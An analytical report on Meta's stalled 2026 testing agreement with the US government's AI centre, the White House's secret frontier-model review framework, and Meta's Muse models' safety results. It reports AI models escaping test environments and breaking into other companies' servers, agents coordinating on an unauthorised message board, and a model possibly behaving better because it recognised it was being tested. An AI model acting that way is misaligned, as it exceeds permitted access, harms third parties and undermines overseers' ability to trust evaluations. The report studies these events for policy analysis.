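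Meta also had an internal data-security problem in June, but nothing connects it to the talks with the Commerce Department. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported on 23 June that Meta had stopped recording its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training because it had left sensitive staff data exposed.

The Mercor breach is poor evidence about Meta's motives. Mercor also worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both investigated the breach in April and had updated their agreements with CAISI by 5 May. It is hard to see why the breach would have made Meta, but not them, reluctant to share models with the government. The argument about spending has a similar weakness, since Google and Microsoft also spend heavily on AI and had agreed to testing.

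Zuckerberg's August essay also suggests that Meta did not have a strong fear for its trade secrets. In it he proposed that AI companies share "intermediate training checkpoints" with the government, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A series of checkpoints could show officials how a model's abilities developed, and would probably reveal more about Meta's methods than tests of the finished model would. He also offered to send technical staff. The essay did not commit Meta to anything, and he wrote it seven weeks after the talks became public. Still, a company determined to keep officials away from its unfinished models would be unlikely to suggest sharing them.

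Meta may have had a narrower concern about secrecy. CAISI can run many tests through a developer's own servers, but classified testing might require a copy of the weights on government machines, and Meta may have wanted strict rules for that copy. If so, the dispute would have been over a clause in the agreement and would be visible in the drafts.

### Models that Meta could not recall

After the May announcement, Live in the Future, a little-known website, pointed out that the five companies with agreements all developed closed models. Meta's open-weight Llama models, which had passed a billion downloads, were not covered by any arrangement for testing before release. CAISI can still download open-weight models and test them, so the site went too far in concluding that Llama was outside any government review.

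The site was describing a gap in the government's coverage, but its observation also suggests a possible reason for Meta not to sign. If CAISI found shortly before a launch that a model gave substantial help with making a biological weapon, the developer of a closed model could strengthen its filters and launch anyway. A developer that intended to publish the weights would have to retrain the model, keep the weights private, or publish them knowing that officials had a record of the danger.

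This was a realistic prospect for Meta, which had rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and hoped to publish the weights of later versions. By August it planned to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Zuckerberg's essay also suggests that he worried less about biological weapons than many people in his industry. He wrote that criminals had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so. He would rather have the government control physical materials than restrict knowledge.

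However, Muse Spark was closed, so Meta could have let CAISI test it in June without endangering an open release. Meta could also have asked to leave open-weight models out of the agreement or deal with them later. Google and OpenAI had done something close to this in practice. Both had agreements, and both publish the weights of some smaller models while keeping their best ones closed.

Avoiding CAISI would not have prevented a bad finding for long, either, because anyone can test an open-weight model on the day of its release. The finding might be more embarrassing then. A voluntary agreement would also have left Meta free to publish the model.

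A draft in which Meta tried to exempt its open-weight models would confirm this explanation. The August framework reportedly excludes such models, but that does not confirm it, because the framework is a separate arrangement and the exclusion came after the June talks.

### Meta's record on outside oversight

A less charitable possibility is that Meta dislikes outside scrutiny. Nobody Mickle and colleagues quoted accused it of this, and its decisions provide evidence both for and against the idea.

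In July 2023 Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts" to guard against major risks, including biological and cyber ones, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). They also agreed to publicly report flaws in their technology. The commitments included no details on who would audit the companies or hold them to account. James Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, warned that technology companies often fail to honour such pledges.

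Meta joined a consortium run by the new AI Safety Institute in February 2024, along with more than 200 other organisations. In May it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations, including by their home governments, "as appropriate". Meta's signature suggests that it did not reject government testing on principle, although "as appropriate" left it a lot of discretion.

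In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, even though its rules normally barred military use. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat those from China. This is good evidence that Meta was willing to work with security agencies, but not much evidence of whether it would accept oversight, since it was giving the agencies a tool to use rather than asking them to judge it.

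Meta's clearest refusal came in July 2025, when it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. The same five companies had CAISI agreements a year later, so in June 2026 Meta was again the only one of the six that had not signed.

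The two cases are similar but differ in their legal backing. Although signing the European code was voluntary, it was a way to show compliance with a binding law that carries large fines. A CAISI agreement has no such law behind it.

Meta was also spending money to oppose state regulation. In August and September 2025 it set up political committees, first in California and then nationally, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. The national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, had a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. Meta said it was acting because inconsistent state laws would hold back American AI. A company with that view could still welcome federal testing as a national alternative to fifty state arrangements.

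Zuckerberg also reportedly helped persuade the White House to cancel the signing of the first draft order in May 2026. His comments to Trump are not public, so this does not necessarily show that he opposed testing.

In August, officials were considering an industry body that would review advanced models before release. It was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar in July. According to a senior White House official cited in Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026), Zuckerberg made his opposition clear when Trump called him in the week of 17 August.

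A second person gave a milder version, also reported in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), in which Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared his own light-touch approach but did not ask him to drop the plan. Both versions suggest that Zuckerberg distrusted strong regulators, but neither concerns CAISI.

Meta has generally accepted commitments that left the final decision with the company and resisted rules that would take it away. A CAISI agreement would leave the decision with Meta, since CAISI cannot block a release. This record suggests that Meta would eventually sign, perhaps after hard bargaining. Its later behaviour is consistent with that pattern, as Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg helped originate the voluntary pact between the White House and AI companies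 that September.

General hostility to oversight would be a more plausible explanation if Meta had refused every form of government access, whatever the terms, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### Fear that a review would lead to intervention

The last explanation is that Meta feared what officials might do with the results. Mickle and colleagues hinted at this in their article about Meta, noting that Anthropic received the directive even though it had given officials a preview of Fable 5.

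Others in the industry had the same worry about different plans. Critics of the FINRA-style body feared that voluntary standards and tests before release would eventually become compulsory, according to *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, compared such a regulator to a department of motor vehicles, with models waiting in line for approval.

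Zuckerberg's own concern was delay. He wrote in the August essay that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to the country's lead over its rivals. He argued that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable when competitors copy innovations so quickly. He opposed a fixed process and timetable for every model. He proposed instead that the government see models during training, so that officials could start fixing vulnerable computer systems without delaying the public release.

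He accepted that a delay may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead, and that the government might sometimes deserve a period of advantage with an advanced model. His comments suggest he would accept early government access but worry about giving officials a reason to postpone a launch. They are the closest thing to direct evidence of Meta's motives, though he was writing about policy in general, after the talks had become public and the administration had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

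Fear of the directive could explain why Meta might have hesitated in mid-June, but not why it had no agreement on 5 May, more than five weeks before the directive. Talk of a formal government review had begun in early May and could have caused some of the same fear.

Staying out of CAISI would also have given Meta little protection, since the warning about Fable 5 had come from Amazon and export law applies whether or not a company has signed anything. Refusing might even have annoyed the officials who had just used that law. Muse Spark's modest hacking ability made a similar order unlikely anyway. On the other hand, testing a model without its safeguards could show officials dangers they would not otherwise see, and Meta already knew that Muse Spark had some. If Meta's negotiators asked CAISI to promise not to pass results to the export-control bureau, that would strongly confirm that fear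 of such an order had kept Meta from signing.

### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the six explanations by how well the public evidence supports them as reasons for the missing signature in June.

| Explanation | What is on record | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfinished negotiations | Meta and anonymous sources both described talks in progress | That the disagreements were ordinary ones |
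| 2. A late start | Muse Spark came out less than four weeks before the May announcement | That officials did not ask Meta earlier |
| 3. Fear of intervention | The directive to Anthropic; Zuckerberg's later objections to delay | That this fear affected the talks |
| 4. Resistance to oversight | The refusal of the EU code; spending on state politics | That Meta saw a voluntary agreement in the same way |
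| 5. Open-weight releases | Meta hoped to publish the weights of later models | That it feared a bad finding before doing so |
| 6. Trade secrets | The Mercor breach; Meta's heavy spending on AI | That either made Meta reluctant |

Only the first explanation has direct support from people who knew about the talks. The second ranks high because the dates fit well, although it cannot explain why Meta had no agreement in 2024. Together they are enough to explain why Meta had not signed by 23 June, without assuming that it objected to testing.

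The next two explanations could be ranked in either order. Meta's resistance to regulation is much better documented than any fear of intervention, but Meta mostly resisted binding rules and had repeatedly accepted voluntary ones. The delays Zuckerberg complained about are closer to the problems a CAISI agreement might have caused. Specific facts count against the last two explanations. Muse Spark was closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI after the same breach.

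## July to September 2026: the unpublished review framework

While Meta was negotiating with the Commerce Department, other officials were writing the review procedure that Trump's June order had called for. They met the order's 1 August deadline, but the White House has not published the resulting framework. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on a 4 August White House meeting, which Meta attended. The rest comes from a list of documents that the government withheld in a lawsuit.

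### The request to OpenAI

Officials began managing AI model releases before they had written any rules for doing so. At their request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates its public release to 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House "told" the company to stagger the release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued for the framework's text, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit the model to partners vetted by the government. The group made this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true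 but cannot yet prove.

There is better evidence that officials were vetting early users by then. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld documents, which includes messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. The list does not name the model, so it could have been OpenAI's or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which some trusted partners regained on 26 June.

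### Drafting in July

The talks took longer than expected. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that an announcement might come within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. Four weeks later the framework was close to final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary.

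OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests while building a model, and the White House agreed. A/B tests compare the results of giving different users different versions of a product. The companies presumably feared that officials would treat every test version as a release.

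No report names Meta among the companies that commented on the draft. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so Meta may have had some say.

### The meeting of 4 August

The White House went through the framework with company staff on Tuesday 4 August. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those attending, and other reports add Google. SiliconANGLE had reported the day before that the companies would meet the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross that coordinates cybersecurity policy.

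Attendees could not scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the companies were therefore relying largely on memory. Every account of the terms warrants some caution, since the journalists' sources may have been working from memory too.

Meta may have accepted the framework that day. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting, including Meta, agreed to the arrangement. If so, Meta agreed six weeks after the New York Times reported that it had not signed up to a different form of government review.

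The evidence for this is thin. Nolan did not attribute the statement to anyone, and Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreements and no participant had publicly described one. The staff the companies sent may only have indicated that the terms were workable. Even a firm agreement would have left Meta free to decide whether to submit each model, because the framework is voluntary. It also would not have given CAISI the access the Commerce Department was seeking in June.

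### The reported terms

Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, based on what several people briefed on the meetings said. Nolan's reporting matches it on most points. The table lists the terms they describe and what remains unclear about each.

| Reported term | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or as a national security risk |
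| A company can give the government the model for up to 30 days before release | Whether the 30 days end at the public release or at the release to trusted partners, as in the June order |
| Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible | How much they can change a model after submitting it |
| The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it | Whether the government or the developer runs that environment |
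| Employees have limited access to the model during the review | Which employees, and whether they can keep using it for some work |
| Various officials carry out the review, not a single office | Which agencies they come from, and who decides if they disagree |
| Trusted partners get the model early | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The first row determines whether the framework applies to a company. In September a source told Axios that the government was basically telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The classified test may be more specific. Officials share its threshold with developers "as appropriate", so a company that has seen it could know much more than the leaked definition suggests. But Axios' sources also said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model, and knowing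 the threshold would not settle either question.

The phrase "national security risks" could also be broader than the June order, which covers only hacking, since biological weapons are a national security risk too. However, Campus Technology describes the framework as applying to models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which is closer to the order.

Asking for versions close to launch lets the evaluators test nearly the same model that the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix whatever they find. In his essay on 10 August, six days after the meeting, Zuckerberg proposed nearly the opposite: showing the government copies of a model saved during training. Meta's public position did not match the framework's reported terms, though there is no evidence that Zuckerberg was responding to the framework.

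The limit on employees is the most surprising term. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff, who would have to stop or restrict their use of the new model while officials examined it. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and a dangerous model can do damage at that stage. In July, OpenAI models escaped their environment during internal tests and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's complaint cites an outside investigation that found about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

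A 30-day limit would probably not have prevented this. According to a conference talk that Nolan describes, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The model was apparently still unreleased in August, so a review of a nearly finished version would have begun long after the trouble started.

Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report such incidents before releasing a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. American companies have disclosed several break-ins by their models anyway, and Meta became the third major developer to do so in the week of the White House meeting.

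### The exclusion of open-weight models

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' sources added that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. This looks backwards as a security measure, because nobody can recall published weights.

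One defence of the exclusion is that open models are less dangerous because they are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 only partly supports this defence. It put the model's hacking ability about four months behind the American frontier, which is a short gap to justify a permanent exemption.

Another defence is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary scheme cannot reach their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He is right, but this does not explain why the framework leaves out American open models, which their developers could volunteer as easily as closed ones.

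Industrial policy may explain the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Nvidia, which makes open models and sells chips to people who run them, took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before. No report says he asked for the exemption.

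The exclusion could help or hurt American developers of open models. They avoid a review of up to a month, which helps those trying to catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Companies working with open weights also did not know whether they could choose to submit a model.

For now the benefit is probably larger. There is no public list of the models the government has reviewed, so customers can hardly favour them. Campus Technology points out that customers also would not know which tests a model had taken or what counted as passing. The balance would change if federal agencies or banks began to ask suppliers for proof of a review.

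The Chinese models that worry US officials remain outside the framework. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could help their developers. The administration has considered other measures against the models, including trade restrictions, an official warning against their use, and a rule that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. These measures might reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but none would let American officials test the models before people could download them.

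### What it would mean for Meta

Meta has released both open-weight and closed models. As reported, the framework would exempt a new open-weight Llama model no matter how capable it was, although a CAISI agreement could still cover it.

Muse Spark is closed, so it meets the first condition in the reported definition. The other conditions depend on undefined terms. The model's hacking ability was modest, so a framework limited to hacking would probably not cover it. If the definition includes biological and chemical weapons, Meta's own high-risk rating would be a strong argument for covering it. Officials would then have to decide whether a model slightly behind its rivals was state of the art.

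A model that starts closed and becomes open, as Meta planned for Muse Spark 1.2, is harder to classify. If officials judge a model by its status at launch, they could review a version that Meta first offers only through its own services, but the framework would not restrict Meta from publishing the weights afterwards. If they judge it by the developer's plans, a company could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights later. It is unclear from the published accounts which test officials would use.

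### The dispute over secrecy

The White House gave little justification for keeping the framework private. The official who confirmed its completion told Axios on 3 August that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

Campus Technology suggests a better reason for keeping the framework unpublished: publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. But the June order already classifies those tests, and an attacker would learn very little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal a decision.

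Critics with different views of AI regulation wanted the text published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger federal rules, argued that the framework could not protect the public "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook", as Nolan reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would decide which models were risky, who would make the decision and how a company could challenge it. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

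Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected from the other side. He told Nolan that the administration seemed headed for a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. On paper the framework is less burdensome, since it compels nothing and Biden's order compelled companies to file reports. Thierer's point about arbitrariness is stronger, because a company can plan around a strict published rule much more easily than around the unwritten preferences of several officials, as OpenAI's experience in June illustrates.

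In September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cited a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Forlini's list of attendees shows that not all of them were excluded, although one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

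Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework, so not knowing its rules may not affect them much at first. It would matter more to a small company whose next model might be advanced enough to qualify. That company would have to plan its launch without knowing whether to allow a month for a review, while its larger competitors had read the document.

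Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted Congress to settle the matter and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", an apparent reference to the National Security Agency's role under the June order. The bill was new in August and does not appear to have become law. Civilian control alone would not guarantee openness, since CAISI is a civilian body and its agreements with developers are also unpublished.

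### What the lawsuit revealed

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified tests. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same order. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

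*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the first response as 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

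The refusal was more informative than the first response because the government had to list what it was withholding. The list includes a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The date supports the White House's statement that it met the deadline. Seven pages is very short for a procedure that has to deal with confidentiality, security, intellectual property and insider threats, which makes the complaints about undefined terms more credible.

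The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited for this covers only properly classified information, but in August an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later. The government also cited exemptions for presidential communications and for information protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions.

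The only record the government cited as the framework's legal basis was a draft executive order dated 24 May. The government may therefore be relying on the president's general authority rather than a particular law. That would be normal for a voluntary programme, but it would be a weak legal basis for making the reviews compulsory.

The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could get a covered model before release. The government said the names come from confidential customer lists sent to the national cyber director's office. Companies therefore seem to propose early users from among their customers for officials to approve.

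Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The records partly support this. They show officials approving who gets early access to some models, but the reported terms don't let officials forbid a release.

### Use of the framework since August

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No revised version is known. The government's list from the end of October contains only the 31 July text, which is modest evidence that officials had not replaced it.

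The government had probably begun to use the framework. The messages about trusted partners continued until 17 September, almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. But no developer seems to have announced that a model went through the new procedure, and the list includes no company or model names. The government is known to have examined Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, but all those reviews began before the framework was finished.

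OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most likely candidate. Axios described it on 9 September as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. It appears to meet every part of the reported definition, and it came out while officials were still sending the messages. There is no similar evidence for any Meta model.

CAISI's part in the framework is unclear. According to Campus Technology, the White House was still deciding in August what NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would do. NIST's description of CAISI's work mentions voluntary agreements with developers but not the framework.

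CAISI had already lost some of its independence by then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. The centre still published assessments of Chinese models in July, so the instruction either had exceptions or did not last. But in November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

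PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had cited a plan for three of them to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, whose office handles the lists of trusted partners. CAISI's staff may therefore be helping with reviews under the framework, although the June order gives the centre no role in it. If they are, the same people could test a developer's models under both a CAISI agreement and the framework.

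## July to December 2026: Meta's later models and commitments

Meta does not appear to have signed a CAISI agreement by 5 December 2026, more than five months after its spokesperson said it hoped to sign one "soon". There is no known announcement by Meta or the Commerce Department, or news report, of a signature. The last clear statements that Meta had not signed are from the week the talks became public. Kuo, for example, wrote on 24 June that Meta was still the only major US developer without an agreement.

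This silence is decent evidence, but not proof, that Meta had not signed an agreement. Meta had told the press that it wanted to sign, and the department had announced its three new agreements in May, so both had a reason to publicise a deal. But NIST disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their agreements only in an announcement about other companies. CAISI, which had stopped publishing its research by November, might also sign an agreement without a press release, or let the talks lapse.

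In June, the simplest explanation for the missing signature was that the two sides were still settling details. That explanation gets less convincing the longer they go without a deal. But Meta may not be responsible for the delay, because it was negotiating with the Commerce Department and the centre's staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News.

There is also no public record of the government testing any of Meta's Muse models. Officials could have tested them without an agreement, either informally or under the August framework. Since July, when Meta began selling developers API access to its models, officials could also have tested them as paying customers, but only after a model's release and with its safeguards on.

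### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, 16 days after the New York Times reported on the talks. The model must have been nearly finished while Meta's policy team was negotiating, so CAISI might have been able to examine it before launch if Meta had signed quickly.

The new version replaced the April model in the Meta AI assistant. Meta also offered it to outside developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model, give it tools and set its instructions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) focuses on the API because the API gives users the most freedom.

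In April Meta had rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. This time it could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, reached its high-risk threshold for cybersecurity as well as for chemical and biological weapons. Elsewhere in the report Meta described the cybersecurity finding more strongly, writing that the model had "demonstrated capabilities that could substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. With safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in every area.

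The table gives Meta's cyber results as the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt. A dash means Meta gave no result.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
| Meta's own hacking puzzles | 72.0 | 89.9 | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 | – |
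| ExploitGym | – | 0.8 | 14.8 | – | 1.4 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 | – |

Muse Spark 1.1 improved a lot in three months. On Cybench, it caught up with Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model Meta had used for comparison in April. But the best models now solve nearly all of Cybench's puzzles, so it barely distinguishes between them. The gap is much wider on CyberGym, which uses real software. GPT-5.5 solved about 18 times as many tasks as Muse Spark 1.1 on ExploitGym, and about 50 times as many on CyScenarioBench.

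The models covered by a threshold based on hacking ability therefore depend heavily on the test used. Muse Spark 1.1, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would all qualify as covered frontier models if officials set the threshold at 90% on Cybench. If they set it at 10% on ExploitGym, only GPT-5.5 would qualify among the three models with scores on that test. The real threshold is secret. If it is Mythos's level of ability, as an official suggested in June, Muse Spark 1.1 would almost certainly have fallen short, since it was far behind even GPT-5.5.

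Meta's threshold does not depend on what other models can do, so a model can be rated high risk even if it is far less capable than its rivals. The API may also have mattered, because developers can connect Muse Spark 1.1 to any tools they choose, which users of the earlier chat assistant could not do. A "high" rating also restricts Meta fairly little, because the company can still release the model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

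Meta could consider a model high risk for hacking even if the government's framework did not cover it. The published terms of the CAISI agreements set no minimum capability, so an agreement could have covered Muse Spark 1.1 whether or not the framework did.

### Safeguards and other risks in version 1.1

Meta again relied on safeguards to justify the release. On one set of requests for help with hacking, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Opus 4.8. On requests about catastrophic cyber misuse, Gemini did slightly better, with a 3.1% attack success rate compared with 3.9% for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's model also refused 5.7% of the harmless requests in the first set, while none of the three rivals refused more than 2.2%.

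Resistance to jailbreaks also improved. On StrongREJECT v2, a general test, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.2% for the April model to 0.5%, level with GPT-5.5. Meta ran many of these tests itself, and outsiders can't exactly repeat the ones that use its private cyber benchmarks.

The biological results changed less. The model's average score on tasks with biological design tools rose from 39.2 to 55.2, still below GPT-5.5 at 67.4. Its score on a test of evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders rose from 54.1 to 63.2. Meta published no rival's score on that test, so readers cannot tell whether 63.2 is unusual. Meta concluded that the new version brought no fundamentally new biological or chemical risk. It refers readers to its April report for the 44 weapons tasks behind the original finding. This suggests that Meta did not run those tasks again.

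Meta kept its rating for loss of control at moderate or lower. Harmful behaviour in a test of AI agents fell from 47.7% for the April model to 1.1%. But the score on a test of situational awareness rose from 29.3% to 55.1%, about the same as its rivals. This test measures how well a model understands what it is and what is happening to it. The model may therefore have behaved better in the agent test partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

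Outsiders did some of the testing, including two third-party red-teaming exercises listed in the report's table of contents, one of them by the security company Gray Swan. Biosecurity consultants supported the work on weapons risks. Meta also gave the model to a small group of external users before launch, but did not name them in its account of the release decision. Neither that account nor the report's summary mentions testing by a government.

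### The break-in during a test

In the first week of August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test run by the security company Irregular, which had also tested the April model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Meta and OpenAI cases as models reaching beyond their test environments. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

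A model that scored 0.5% on CyScenarioBench could still break into a real company, which may be a much easier target than the hard problems that benchmark designers choose. The incident is a good reason not to treat low scores on the hardest tests as proof that a model is harmless. It also makes Meta's high-risk rating for hacking look sensible.

It is weaker evidence about loss of control. A model in a hacking test usually has instructions to attack something, and it may treat a real machine as part of the exercise. That is different from knowingly ignoring its limits, though the difference might matter little to the company whose machine was attacked.

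The incident complicates the case for more outside testing because Irregular was doing what supporters of independent evaluation want, and the test itself caused the harm. CAISI's evaluators measure the same abilities, so they need to contain models just as carefully. A CAISI agreement would have added another tester without guaranteeing better containment. But a company that skipped such tests would first learn what its model could do through its customers' use of it.

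### From Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Wonder

Meta updated Muse Spark quickly that summer. By 10 August, 32 days after the release of version 1.1, version 1.2 was running Muse Code, a programming tool in which several agents work on one task (Chakraborty 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Code Beta for AI Coding*). Meta had released version 1.3 by the middle of October.

If the government had spent a full 30 days reviewing each version, and Meta had waited for the results, the review of 1.2 would have filled almost the whole gap after 1.1. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because reviews can overlap with other work. The pace of Meta's releases makes Zuckerberg's August complaint about delays easier to understand. It also shows why CAISI would want a standing agreement, since officials could hardly negotiate access to each version separately.

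Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls them its most capable models and claims state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks for AI agents, such as dealing with an insurance claim. Meta sold Muse Wonder through its API and Muse Code, offered Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers, and planned to add Muse Wonder to its consumer assistant soon.

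Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). In April it acknowledged gaps in coding and long tasks, but it now reports leading results on benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. Meta made these comparisons itself, and after the Llama 4 episode an outside check would make them more convincing.

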